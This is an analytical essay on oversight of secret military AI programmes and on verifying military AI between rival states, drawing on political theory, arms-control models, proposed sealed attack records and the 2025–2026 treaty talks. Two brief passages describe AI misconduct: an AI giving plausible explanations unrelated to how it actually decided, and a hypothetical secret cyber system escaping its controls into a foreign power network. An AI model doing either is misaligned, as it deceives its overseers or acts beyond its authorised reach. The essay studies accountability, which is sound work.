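A claim about an unacknowledged AI programme deserves more attention if it includes details an investigator can check. "They have an AI that chooses targets" is almost impossible to refute, but if a source says "The contractor ran 2,000 chips for this in March, and the sea trial failed", an investigator with clearance can ask for the records of the chip use and the trial.

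### Checking testimony against records

Witnesses are most useful when the records are false but consistent, like the Cambodia bombing reports that Major Hal Knight exposed. An engineer could similarly reveal that a computing job logged as weather forecasting had trained a recognition model.

Records are better than insiders' accounts for establishing how often something happened. The Lavender officers could say how quickly they approved names, but not how long the rest of the army took. If the system logged when each officer opened a file and when he approved it, an investigator could calculate the typical time across all 37,000 names.

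Even then, the investigator would need to ask the officers what the times meant. An approval after 20 seconds could mean that nobody checked the name properly, or that another analyst had spent two hours on it the day before. If the officers said there had been no earlier analyst, she could check their answer by looking for notes from an earlier analysis.

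## Arguments about accountability when programmes are secret

An investigator with clearance could check the Lavender officers' memories against the system's logs, but almost no citizen could. Accountability means having to explain a decision to someone who can impose consequences, such as a legislature, a court or the voters. Political theorists and lawyers have long disagreed about how far accountability is possible when the decision is secret. Most of their arguments predate military AI but apply to it fairly directly.

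### Consenting to a policy nobody can see

An essay on the Blog of the APA (2026), the American Philosophical Association's site, argues that people can't hold officials to account if they don't know what the officials are doing and why. It also argues that secrecy shuts citizens out of decisions made in their name, which it considers a loss even when officials decide well.

The political theorist Dennis Thompson argued in his 1999 essay "Democratic Secrecy" that citizens need publicity to control their government, but that some policies they would probably support stop working once they are public. Publishing the number plates of unmarked police cars, for example, would make the cars useless. The government therefore cannot ask citizens to approve the details of such a policy without revealing them.

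Thompson argued that citizens can openly discuss and approve the rules for keeping secrets without discussing the secrets themselves. He called this "second order publicity about first order secrecy". In a 1996 book, he and Amy Gutmann set a stricter test. Under it, officials may hide the details of a policy but not the policy itself, and they must admit that they are hiding the details. Citizens must also be able to judge the policy in advance and review the details afterwards.

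Immanuel Kant had proposed a weaker test, which requires only that the principle behind an action could be made public. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, the action itself can stay secret. But officials can apply this test alone, and those convinced they are right will nearly always find that their actions pass.

The American waiver for secret programmes meets Thompson's looser standard because Congress passed the law openly and anyone can read the conditions under which the Secretary of Defense may restrict reports. But a waived programme fails the stricter standard, because citizens cannot debate a policy they have never heard of, and they can review it later only if somebody declassifies it.

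*The People's Right to Know and State Secrecy (2018)* builds on Thompson to defend secrecy laws. People disagree about which government information they need, so a legislature has to decide what the right to know covers. The state may keep the rest secret, and the same democratic process therefore creates both the right and the secrecy. This is a good argument for letting the state keep some secrets, but a much weaker one for any particular secret, because Congress approved the waiver without knowing which programmes it would cover.

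### Secrets that nobody knows to ask about

Some secrets are easier to challenge than others. If an agency admits that it has photographs of prisoners and refuses to release them, a journalist can demand them. If nobody outside knows that the photographs exist, nobody will ask. The law professor David Pozen calls the first kind of secret shallow and the second deep, terms he takes from the sociologist Kim Lane Scheppele. Pozen (2010), in *Deep Secrecy*, treats depth as a matter of degree and measures it in four ways:

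- how many people know that the secret exists
- how many different kinds of people know
- how much they know
- whether they find out early enough to influence the policy

The second measure is the most useful for oversight. Pozen imagines a CIA plot to assassinate a foreign prime minister. Telling another dozen intelligence officers would change little, since they have similar training and loyalties, but telling a few Justice Department lawyers might stop the plot, because their job is to enforce the law.

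By these measures, an unacknowledged programme known to the full defence committees is a shallower secret than a waived programme known only to the committees' leaders, though the public knows nothing about either.

The usual remedies also fail against deep secrets, because someone who files a freedom of information request or a lawsuit has to know roughly what to ask for. Pozen warns that strengthening these remedies could even encourage officials to hide a programme's existence so that nobody can use the remedies against it.

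The depth of a secret depends heavily on how broadly someone describes it. During the Second World War, the public expected the US government to develop weapons in secret, but hardly anyone expected it to run radiation experiments on people. Few people would be surprised to learn of secret software that recognises tanks, but many more would be if the software chose people to kill without an officer's approval. An official could describe both as "AI for targeting" and claim that the public had fair warning. Pozen admits that he has no general rule for choosing the right level of detail, which is a weakness if a court or committee wants to apply his scheme.

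Pozen argues that the usual reasons for secrecy rarely justify hiding that a secret exists. The submarine-finding software could be one of the exceptions, because just learning that it exists would tip off a rival. He accepts that some deep secrets may be harmless. For those that must stay hidden from the public, he wants more kinds of official to know about them.

### Whether anyone can be trusted to judge

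Involving more officials helps only if they use their access honestly, and the political theorist Rahul Sagar doubts that citizens could ever tell whether they do. In *On Combating the Abuse of State Secrecy* (2007), he asks who should decide whether a secret is justified, and finds a problem with every candidate.

The executive branch knows most about the harm that disclosure would cause, but it is also the branch under suspicion. Sagar compares relying on its judgement to asking a suspect to supply the evidence. Gutmann and Thompson's test has the same problem, because explaining why a programme must stay secret can reveal what it is. Officials would so decide how much they could safely explain, and citizens might get only very general reasons.

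Sagar's example was the US intelligence budget. Officials had refused for decades to publish the total, and William Colby, a former CIA director, had predicted that releasing a single figure would soon lead to a debate about the details. The government now publishes two totals a year and still keeps the breakdown secret, so Colby seems to have been too pessimistic. But Sagar's point still holds, because outsiders could not test the prediction until officials released the figures.

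Legislators depend on the executive for information about secret programmes. Most members of the Senate Intelligence Committee learned from the press that President George W. Bush had authorised wiretapping without warrants. "What do I know?" said one of them, Ron Wyden. "I'm only on the Intelligence Committee." Even with full access, a committee might act for partisan reasons, helping to hide an abuse by a president of its own party or revealing a justified secret to embarrass one from the opposing party.

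Judges usually defer to officials' predictions of harm and check little more than the procedure. A later inquiry can work in public, but it comes after the damage is done, and officials may have destroyed the documents by then, as some did in the Iran-Contra affair.

That leaves people who leak to journalists. They don't need the executive's permission, and Sagar notes that leaks revealed most of the major abuses of that period. But nobody elected the leakers, and readers can't check an anonymous source. Judith Miller's reports in the New York Times on Iraq's supposed weapons relied on such sources and helped make the case for war. Other journalists later exposed the problems with her reporting, and Sagar thinks a competitive press can sometimes correct itself this way. He leaves open whether leaks do more good than harm.

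Sagar argues that citizens have no good reason to trust secret oversight, even if it sometimes works, because they can't see when it does. That is true, but it is a demanding standard. A cover-up that needs the silence of both parties' leaders, an inspector general and an outside auditor is much harder to sustain than one that needs the silence of a single office. Citizens can therefore reasonably have more confidence in oversight by several bodies than by one, even without seeing any of the evidence. This holds only if the overseers look at different evidence, since eight legislators who all watch the same slide presentation are hardly a better check than two.

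### The double black box

In a July 2025 interview with Lawfare, a US website on national security law, Ashley Deeks described a "double black box" in which the outer box is ordinary government secrecy and the inner box is the AI. Engineers can see a neural network's inputs and outputs but often can't trace why it produced a particular answer. Even an official with access to a secret programme may therefore be unable to explain a decision.

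Like AI systems, people are hard to understand, and they often invent reasons for what they did. Deeks accepts this but points out that a committee can keep questioning a cabinet secretary until the answers make sense. An AI system may give a plausible explanation that has nothing to do with how it reached its answer.

Congress is potentially the strongest check, because it controls funding and can investigate, but Deeks thinks it has too few resources and is too divided to understand the technology well. It might not know that an AI tool contributed to an intelligence report or caused a weapon to fail, so it wouldn't know which incidents to investigate. Autonomous cyber weapons could also start a conflict before Congress could vote on it. Competition with China gives both parties a reason not to ask awkward questions.

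She expects even less of the courts. Judges could encourage more explainable systems by demanding explanations in ordinary cases, such as disputes over benefits decisions. The secret court that approves foreign intelligence surveillance could also ask how an AI tool picked out a suspect.

Executive branch lawyers may struggle to find out what data a system learned from, especially if a contractor trained it. They may also become involved only after the agency has bought the software, when they can do little except deal with any problems. Deeks hypothesises that power will shift from the State and Justice Departments towards agencies that use AI heavily, such as the Pentagon and the CIA.

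An experiment that Deeks describes suggests that programmers who write the law into software would still have to interpret it. Lisa Shay and her colleagues gave 52 programmers the same driving data and asked them to write software that enforced a speed limit. One group followed the letter of the law, another its intent, and a third a detailed specification. The groups issued very different numbers of tickets, because they had to decide, for example, whether three seconds of speeding counted. The rules on whom an army may attack are far less precise than a speed limit. A lawyer who approved targeting software as lawful would be approving many choices by its programmers that she had never seen.

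The experiment doesn't show that software would follow the law less well than soldiers. Deeks considers it reasonable to argue that AI might eventually cause fewer civilian deaths because it doesn't get tired or angry. But someone would have to measure whether it did, and keeping a programme secret limits who can do that.

### Deeks's remedies and Patel's criticisms

Deeks's main proposal is a law modelled on the rules for covert action. The president would have to personally approve each high-risk use of AI after hearing from several agencies and their lawyers, and then notify Congress. Deeks also proposes banning AI from nuclear command and control, creating a joint congressional committee on AI, and setting up an independent board of experts with access to classified work. The executive branch would have to explain publicly how it intends to use AI.

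Faiza Patel, who works on national security at the Brennan Center, a US law institute, reviewed Deeks's book in *Peering into the 'Double Black Box' of National Security and AI* (2025). Patel agrees with much of the book but doubts that covert action is a good model. A covert operation is a distinct event that the president can approve and report, whereas battlefield software may run all day and produce a constant stream of recommendations. Congress would have to decide which recommendations it wanted to hear about and whether its members and staff could understand what they were told.

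Her criticism seems right for individual recommendations. Deeks's law might still work if the president had to approve each type of use, such as "ranking vehicles for attack in this region", and approve it again whenever the model or the region changed.

Patel also asks who decides what an "appropriate" level of human judgment is under the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons, and who is accountable if the use of such a weapon breaks the laws of war. She worries that public explanations could be boilerplate. But the government has released censored versions of secret surveillance court opinions, so it can evidently disclose more than it usually does. She also suggests publishing summaries of the AI inventories required by President Biden's 2024 memorandum, but President Trump removed the basis for this when he rescinded the memorandum in 2026.

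Patel is sceptical of Deeks's idea that technology companies could restrain the government. Anthropic later tried to do so by refusing to drop two of its limits on the use of its models, and the Pentagon moved its classified work to other suppliers. This mostly supports Patel's view, although the public did learn a good deal from the dispute.

In the interview, Deeks had already addressed a related objection, that questions from Congress can't open the "inner box" of how an AI system reaches its decisions. If a committee regularly asks why a system chose one target over another, officials have a reason to buy systems whose choices can be at least partly explained. Congress can also withhold money until a system reaches a set level of accuracy, but only if the committee understands the accuracy figure.

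### A waived targeting programme

Suppose the Pentagon runs a waived programme that searches drone video for trucks carrying missiles. Once a year, officials brief eight legislators, who may not bring or consult technical staff. The officials show them a slide that lists the software's accuracy as 95 per cent.

The slide's 95 per cent figure comes from a test on 10,000 trucks, of which 100 carried missiles. The software found 95 of the 100, but it also wrongly flagged 495 of the 9,900 ordinary trucks, or 5 per cent. Of the 590 trucks it flagged, 84 per cent were therefore ordinary. The figure is correct, but a legislator could easily conclude from it that 95 per cent of the flagged trucks carried missiles.

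| | Could they detect the problem? | Could they order a change? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Officers using the software | They might notice individual mistakes | They can reject a target but not alter the software |
| The contractor's engineers | Yes, in the tests, but they may never learn the results of strikes | Only with the Pentagon's agreement |
| The programme's managers | Yes, if they ask for the full results | Yes |
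| The inspector general | Yes, once an investigator has access and a reason to look | No, but the office can recommend one |
| The eight legislators | Probably not from the slide | Not directly, though they can press officials or try to cut the money |
| A judge | Only if somebody who knows about the programme sues | Possibly, unless secrecy ends the case |

The people best able to spot the problem work for the programme or depend on it for income. The legislators are independent of it but do not know the false alarm figure. If they learned it and wanted to cut the funding, they would have to persuade colleagues to vote for the cut without telling them why.

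Suppose an officer approves a strike on a truck that secret software has picked out, and the truck turns out to be full of farm workers. The commander, the Secretary and the president are formally responsible, but everyone involved has an excuse. The officer relied on approved software, the contractor passed the test it was given, and the Secretary briefed Congress. The victims' families may know about the strike but not about the software's role in it. Voters can't punish legislators for failing to question a briefing they don't know took place. Anyone who could impose a penalty is therefore either in the executive branch or one of the eight legislators who were briefed, and those legislators may still think the software works.

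### The case for telling only a few people

The best argument for limited briefing is that a leak could get people killed and ruin the programme, because the missile crews would then disguise their trucks. Every extra person who knows is another possible source of a leak, and briefing them creates more meetings, messages and documents for a spy to find. Pozen accepts both points.

Legislators may be especially likely to leak. They gain from publicity in a way that engineers don't, and the Constitution protects members of Congress from prosecution for what they say in debate. Officials who expect a leak might also tell the whole committee less than they would tell eight people in private, in which case the smaller briefing could be better.

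Pozen calls the theory that Congress leaks more than the executive "not implausible", but he knew of nobody inside or outside the Bush administration who had produced evidence for it. Secrets shared with few people also leak, as Timber Wind did with only 100 people cleared for it.

How much wider access adds to the risk of a leak depends on how many people already know. Suppose 300 engineers, officers and managers have access, and each has a 0.1 per cent chance of leaking in a given year. The chance of at least one leak is about 26 per cent. Adding 150 legislators, each ten times as likely to leak as an engineer, would raise it to about 84 per cent. Adding four technical auditors instead, each as likely to leak as a legislator, would raise it to only about 29 per cent. These rates are invented, but the argument for limited briefing is clearly much stronger against opening the programme to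 whole committees than against adding a few specialists.

### Adding auditors without publicity

Pozen's evidence about limited briefings comes from covert action, where the law lets a president limit some notices to the "Gang of Eight", the leaders of both houses and of their intelligence committees. The Bush administration often barred these eight from sharing what they learned, even with cleared staff. Pozen says the briefings led to little resistance at the time, and he considers letting cleared staff attend the simplest and most important reform.

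The same change would help with the missile trucks. The defence committees could employ a few technical auditors with the same clearances and polygraph tests as the programme's engineers. The auditors would work on the programme's own computers and report their findings only to the eight legislators. Any competent auditor would start by asking about false alarms. The auditors could then choose their own test videos, break down the errors by region, and check that the version in use was the one that had passed the test.

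Auditors would not have to understand how the software works internally to show that it makes errors. A drug trial can show that a medicine harms patients before anyone knows why, and a test can likewise show that software mistakes farm trucks for missile launchers. However, a test only covers the conditions the auditors thought to include.

Gary Christle quickly discovered the A-12 bomber's cost overrun, which shows how much one outside specialist can add, but his superiors then softened or omitted his estimate. Auditors would therefore need to report directly to legislators, who would need a practical way to act, such as withholding part of the money until the software passed a new test.

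Sagar's objection still applies, since the auditors would be one more group working in secret. But their main task would be narrower than judging whether a secret is justified. Two auditors from different parties could easily disagree about whether the programme should exist, but they should count the same number of trucks.

Congress could require these audits in a public law, which would meet Thompson's looser standard. Publishing the number of waived AI programmes each year would give citizens more information, but a rise from zero to one might alert a rival. A yearly statement on whether the auditors got all the access they asked for would be much safer, although citizens would still have to trust the auditors.

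## Verifying military AI between states that keep secrets

Auditors with clearances can inspect a secret programme because they work for the government that runs it, but a rival government has no such access. If it asked to see systems that its own forces might have to fight, the host would have good reason to refuse even if it had done nothing wrong.

### Seeing enough, but not too much

In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) model this problem mathematically. Weapons are expensive, so two rivals should both gain by agreeing to build fewer, yet they rarely make such agreements. The usual explanation is that each fears the other will cheat in secret. Coe and Vaynman argue that a state could end its rival's fear by letting inspectors go anywhere, and ask why it doesn't.

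In their model, state B can secretly invest in a new weapon and state A wants to stop it. The investment costs B an amount *k* and succeeds with probability λ. If it fails, A still detects the attempt with probability τ, which is higher when B admits inspectors. B will keep an agreement not to arm if

δ × [λ + τ(1 − λ)] × S ≥ δ × λ × G − k

S is the most that A can offer B as a reward for complying, G is how much better off B would be with the weapon than under punishment, and δ discounts the future. The left side is the reward multiplied by the chance of losing it, and the right side is B's expected gain from cheating. Better inspection raises τ and makes cheating less attractive. Coe and Vaynman call this the transparency requirement.

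An agreement must also protect the security of the state being inspected. Inspectors who check a base for banned missiles learn its layout and weak points. If the inspecting state would learn so much that it would rather attack or build up its own forces than keep the agreement, the other state will not let the inspectors in.

The model implies that the two states could always reach a deal, however tempting cheating was, if inspections revealed only whether B was cheating. The obstacle to a deal is therefore the other information that inspectors see.

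Coe and Vaynman test this on three historical periods. Iraq obstructed the most intrusive inspections in the 1990s because it believed the United States would use the findings to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. Between the world wars, the great powers limited large warships, which spies could count, but not armies or air forces. Most Cold War agreements covered weapons that each side could monitor from outside. The arms races in these periods account for almost 40 per cent of the world's military spending over two centuries.

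The cases fit the model well, but they can't show how often inspection was the main obstacle. Perry World House's *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* argues that rivals first have to want a deal, and that today they don't seem to want one.

### A worked example

This example uses invented numbers and omits most of the model. Suppose a state gains 3 if it cheats undetected and loses 9 if inspectors catch it. With a 25 per cent chance of detection, its average gain from cheating is 0.75 × 3 − 0.25 × 9 = 0. Inspectors therefore need at least a 25 per cent chance of catching it.

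The state values the agreement at 2. The access needed for a 25 per cent chance of detection would expose secrets it values at 2.5, so signing would leave it worse off and it refuses. The table assumes that the loss of secrets rises in proportion to the chance of detection.

| Chance of detection | Average gain from cheating | Value of secrets exposed | What the state does |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
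| 10% | 1.8 | 1.0 | Signs, then cheats |
| 15% | 1.2 | 1.5 | Signs, then cheats |
| 25% | 0 | 2.5 | Refuses to sign |
| 30% | −0.6 | 3.0 | Refuses to sign |

The state would not both sign the agreement and keep it at any level of access. A harsher punishment could change that. If the penalty for getting caught were 17 instead of 9, a 15 per cent chance of detection would be enough to deter cheating. A less revealing inspection would also work. If inspectors could achieve a 25 per cent chance of detection while exposing secrets worth only 1.5, the state would sign.

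Coe and Vaynman assume that inspectors sometimes miss cheating but never accuse an honest state. This seems optimistic for AI, given the fuel and computing records discussed earlier. If inspectors wrongly accused an honest state 5 per cent of the time, the state would lose an average of 0.45 under the original penalty, reducing the agreement's value to it from 2 to 1.55. Under the harsher penalty, the average loss would be 0.85.

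### Why AI makes this harder

According to Coe and Vaynman, inspections have to be more intrusive when a weapon is small, quick to deploy or similar to civilian equipment. They therefore expect warships to be much easier to limit than cyber weapons. Military AI is more like a cyber weapon than a warship in these respects.

A drone that needs an operator's command to fire may differ only in its software from one that chooses its own targets. Altmann (2024), in *Verification Is Possible*, points out that armed forces would consider an inspection of the control software much too intrusive. Even if they allowed it and the inspectors found nothing wrong, engineers could load a different version soon afterwards. Altmann concludes that nobody can confirm in advance that such a weapon cannot attack by itself.

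Civilian and military systems also share hardware. The chips that train a weather model can train a targeting model, and Help Net Security's *Proving what a military AI model will do is the real problem* notes that the finished models may look the same too. In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe (2023) describe the resulting dilemma for arms control in general: states want to limit a military technology but keep its civilian uses.

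Demonstrating a model can reveal as much as handing it over. An inspector who could run 10,000 pictures through a model that recognises tanks would learn how well it worked, but also which camouflage defeated it.

Nuclear inspectors have sometimes been able to check compliance with a treaty using a measurement that reveals little else. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, give the example of two Soviet missiles, the SS-20 and the SS-25, that looked the same from outside. A 1987 treaty banned only the SS-20, and inspectors told the two apart by measuring the neutrons coming from their warheads. Fujimoto and Benz, who work at a US national laboratory, say no equivalent measurement exists for AI. Researchers can examine a model's internal workings, but not yet well enough to produce evidence that experts would generally accept.

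### Four rules and what inspectors would look for

How badly inspection and secrecy conflict depends on what the states have agreed.

| Rule | What inspectors would check | What they might learn | An easy way to cheat |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ban on a type of weapon | Whether anyone has built or used it | The contents of bases and the design of weapons | Keep autonomy as an unused software setting |
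| Human control of attacks | Who chose each target, and how | Tactics and the quality of sensors | Have an officer approve targets without looking |
| Limit on training | Chips, electricity and computing jobs | The size and location of data centres | Train a small model or copy an existing one |
| Promise to test | Whether tests took place and what they found | The system's weaknesses | Set an easy test |

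A ban on all armed uncrewed vehicles would be the simplest to check, because inspectors on the ground could see bomb bays and weapon mounts. But Altmann counts around 40 countries that already have armed drones, and doubts that they will give them up. A ban on autonomous weapons alone would be more realistic but much harder to check.

Wreckage could help investigators work out whether a drone acted autonomously. Kallenborn (2025), in *Verifying Who Pulled the Trigger*, notes that Russia and Ukraine have built and fielded more than a million drones, many of which end up on the ground, where investigators can collect them. A drone with no means of receiving commands very probably acted autonomously. Kallenborn also thinks that a drone without a specialised AI chip very probably did not, but this seems too strong, because a simple recognition model can run on an ordinary small processor. Military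 drones may also encrypt their data or destroy themselves.

Behaviour can also suggest that drones are operating autonomously. A drone may react faster than a person could, or hundreds may adjust to events together when there can't be enough operators to fly them. A fast reaction isn't proof, though, because a human could have made the decision earlier.

Verifying a limit on training would rely on the chip and power accounting described earlier, which works for very large models but misses most target-recognition software. A promise to test is the easiest of the four to keep, but it gives a rival the least information. A state could honestly report that its software had passed every test while keeping the tests secret. Publishing the results would show its enemies when the software fails.

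### Sealed records of attacks

A human-control rule has one advantage over the others, which is that inspectors can check it after the fighting, when the details matter less. Gubrud and Altmann (2013), in *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention*, proposed a way to do this without giving inspectors the details of every attack:

1. The operator's console records the video on the screen, the operator's hands on the controls, the commands, and codes identifying the operator and the responsible commander.
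2. A program turns this record into a short code called a *hash*. If anyone later changes even one bit of the record, it will produce a different hash, and nobody can reconstruct the record from the hash.
3. A "glass box", a device whose hardware and software are public, stores the hash and the time.
4. The console sends the hash to another glass box on the weapon, which has also noted when the weapon fired. The command has to come before the shot.
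5. Inspectors from a treaty organisation collect the hashes on regular visits. The state keeps the records.
6. Later, the inspectors ask for the records of particular attacks, compute the hashes again and check that they match.

Altmann suggests waiting some months, though probably not much more than a year, before asking about an attack. Inspectors could pick attacks at random or ask about suspicious ones.

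Random checks could be effective even if inspectors see only a small share of the records. Suppose a state logs 1,000 drone attacks in a year and lets software choose the target in 30 of them. Inspectors who ask for 50 records at random, or one in 20, have about a 79 per cent chance of picking at least one of the 30, far above the 25 per cent needed in the earlier example. They would still have to recognise from the record that software had chosen the target.

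The hash shows that nobody has altered the record since the attack, but not that the record was accurate to begin with. An officer could barely look at a target chosen by software before pressing the button, as the Israeli officers reportedly did with Lavender. The video and times would at least show how long he had looked. A state could also try to feed the console a staged recording. Gubrud and Altmann admit that it is difficult to prove that a particular person gave a command.

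The bigger weakness is that the method covers only weapons that the state has registered and fitted with glass boxes. If a secret drone carried out an attack, inspectors would have no hash for it and could not pick the attack from the list.

Gubrud and Altmann called their idea a conceptual sketch. Eleven years later, Altmann's list of remaining work still included building the glass boxes, testing them in simulations and studying how states might cheat. He expects the cost to be negligible, since armed forces already record their remote-controlled attacks, and thinks the main problem is political will. A method that nobody has tried in a realistic exercise is a weak basis for a treaty, even if he is right about the cost.

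### Checking a model without seeing it

A state could seal a model in the same way as a record, by giving inspectors a hash of the model's file. The inspectors could later confirm that a file they were shown was the same one, but they couldn't learn from the hash what the model does.

They could learn a little more from a *zero-knowledge proof*, a mathematical method for convincing someone that a statement is true without revealing the information behind it. For example, a state might prove that the sealed model had labelled 980 of 1,000 test pictures correctly, without showing any of the model's parameters.

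In 2024 Haochen Sun, Jason Li and Hongyang Zhang reported that their system, zkLLM, could produce a proof for a complete run of a language model with 13 billion parameters in under 15 minutes. That is fast enough for an occasional check but far too slow for monitoring a drone that processes 30 images a second. Baker and colleagues add that the earlier systems they cite hide a model's parameters but not its architecture (the arrangement of its calculations), which developers often treat as highly sensitive.

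Even a perfect proof would show only that a particular model gave particular answers, not that the weapon carried that model or how the model would behave on pictures outside the test. The proof could also reveal a secret, since a state that proved its software could find submarines in recorded data would be disclosing that the software worked.

Altmann points to nuclear disarmament as a precedent for practical trials, since governments in that field have jointly tested inspection methods before any treaty required them. Britain and Norway, for instance, practised inspecting the dismantling of a mock warhead. A similar exercise with a mock drone and an invented military would expose no real secrets.

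Scher and Thiergart rate physical inspection of military production sites as highly feasible within two to four years, ideally in a form that protects secrets. They add that political will and the loss of privacy are likely to be large barriers, and that inspectors would struggle to look for weapons nobody had thought of. If Coe and Vaynman are right that the loss of privacy is most of the problem, the high rating gives little reason for optimism.

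### The treaty talks on autonomous weapons

The main talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. Its 128 member states make decisions by consensus, so a single government can block one.

A group of governmental experts on lethal autonomous weapons systems (GGE on LAWS) met for 30 days between 2024 and 2026 to work out what an agreement might contain. Its draft *Rolling text* (December 2025) would prohibit autonomous weapons whose effects the user can't anticipate and limit. It also calls for "context-appropriate human judgement and control".

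Under the draft, each state would check itself. It should review the legality of its own weapons, test them, and have internal procedures for investigating incidents. The draft encourages states to share their legal review practices, but only voluntarily and with allowance for national security. It provides for no inspectors or weapons declarations, and gives states no right to demand each other's records.

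Its definition is also limited to systems that identify, select and attack a target without a human operator stepping in. This would exclude the submarine-finding software, and it would exclude a system like Lavender if officers approved each strike.

The experts adopted a final version by consensus on 4 September 2026. According to the automatic transcript in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, Austria complained that a few delegations had made fundamental changes at the last minute and that important paragraphs were gone. The group's chair listed the topics the final version covers, from human control to accountability, but did not mention verification.

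Russia told the same meeting that it saw no convincing case for new restrictions and that each state should decide how to exercise human control. If each state did so, inspectors would have no common standard to apply, even if states let them in. Türkiye accepted the report on the understanding that it created no new legal obligations, according to another United Nations transcript.

The review conference ended in the early hours of 21 November 2026. States agreed that the expert group should develop an instrument within two years and recommend whether it should be legally binding, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). Yeni Şafak's *Cenevre'de ölümcül otonom silahlar için mutabakat sağlandı* reports that the conference president, the Swiss diplomat Julien Thöni, said states might also choose a mixture of binding and non-binding parts.

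InfoCom's *ΟΗΕ* (2026), a Greek news report, says that about 100 countries wanted binding rules soon, but that big arms producers, including the United States, Russia and Israel, opposed them. In October, 163 states had backed a UN resolution calling for negotiations on an instrument. Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026) had asked for a one-year mandate to negotiate a new protocol.

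The reported outcome does not commit states to verification, although they could add such a commitment during two years of drafting. The conference set a poor precedent because it never reviewed how states were carrying out the existing convention, and some formal sessions were cancelled over procedural disputes that diplomats blamed on Russian objections.

Some campaigners and researchers would rather leave the consensus forum. AMC Insights (2026), from Uppsala University, suggests copying the process that produced the ban on cluster munitions, in which a group of willing states set a deadline and voted. Such a treaty could include inspections from the start, but the states most likely to have secret military AI would probably not join it. AMC Insights partly concedes this, saying that the largest military powers would not be bound at first.

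### The summit and the US–China dialogue

Governments have also discussed military AI at summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM). The third took place in February 2026, five months later than planned, according to SIPRI, a Swedish institute that studies arms and conflict.

An expert commission had advised the organisers in September 2025. According to *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails*, from the Canadian research institute CIGI, the commission wanted people to remain responsible for military AI throughout its life and governments to bar AI from authorising nuclear strikes. It also recommended a permanent forum for talks and a network of specialists. None of these proposals would let one state inspect another. CIGI thinks calling for such conditions is increasingly futile now that US strategy promises dominance in autonomous weapons.

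The United States and China announced a dialogue on AI in September 2026, along with a channel for warning each other about incidents. ChinaTechNews's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' statements. Washington's refers to "super intelligence", its current name for AI, while Beijing's refers to AI. Both governments promise to exchange views on risks and benefits, but neither quoted passage mentions verifying the other side's claims.

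In November the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said he expected the US and China to share good practice in testing advanced models before release, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik. Sharing a testing method is useful, but it doesn't show that anyone has used it on a particular military system.

The incident channel would also face a conflict between transparency and security. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, says both governments would first have to require their own companies to report serious incidents, then agree on which were serious enough to pass on. He thinks the channel's survival would depend on how it protected sensitive information.

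Suppose a secret American cyber system escaped its controls and entered a Chinese power company's network. A prompt warning might prevent a crisis, but it would also reveal that the system existed. Officials might still warn China if the danger was great enough. They could also blame "a software fault", and China would have no way to check.

### What openness can achieve without inspections

States often keep agreements that nobody verifies. Gubrud and Altmann cite the bans on expanding bullets and blinding lasers, which states regularly respect even without inspectors. For landmines and cluster munitions, a network of campaigners does much of the monitoring and publishes its findings.

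Fujimoto and Benz think it may be too early for treaties on military AI, because governments are still deciding how they want to use it. They favour *confidence-building measures*, such as publishing policies or telling rivals about research, to reduce misunderstandings without limiting weapons. If two navies each explained when their drone boats were allowed to fire, a commander would be less likely to mistake a routine manoeuvre for an attack. Altmann's sealed records could also start as a confidence-building measure, with a trusted intermediary holding the hashes.

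GIGA, a German research institute, judges that voluntary measures, such as the non-binding principles on military AI in the US Political Declaration, are clearly insufficient. The history of biological weapons supports this view. The 1972 treaty that bans them has no formal verification, and the Soviet Union ran a very large secret programme after joining it. Biological weapons seem a closer comparison than blinding lasers, because secret AI could be valuable enough to tempt a state to cheat. Armies had less use for blinding lasers, which may have made them easier to give up.

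Voluntary openness is still useful for programmes that governments acknowledge. It can make accidents less likely, and published rules give critics something to compare with later conduct. But a government's public declarations by definition omit its unacknowledged programmes, so they can be correct but incomplete. The government's own diplomats might sincerely believe that nothing is missing, since they may not have access to the programmes.

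A right to inspect undeclared sites would partly close this gap. The chemical weapons treaty lets any member demand a "challenge inspection" of any site in another member's territory, and *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* cites this as a precedent for AI. According to Baker and colleagues, no member has ever used the right. The accuser must also know where to look, which is easier with a chemical plant than with a model that runs on a ship's existing computers.

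A state that learned of a secret programme from a spy might say nothing. Coe and Vaynman mention research on this dilemma, in which revealing evidence of cheating can make the source useless for detecting it again. South Africa opened its old nuclear records to inspectors only after giving up its bombs.

Secret weapons that have been fired are the most likely to be discovered. If a treaty required glass boxes and investigators found the wreck of an armed drone without one, they would have evidence of an unregistered weapon, but they might still have to prove who sent it.
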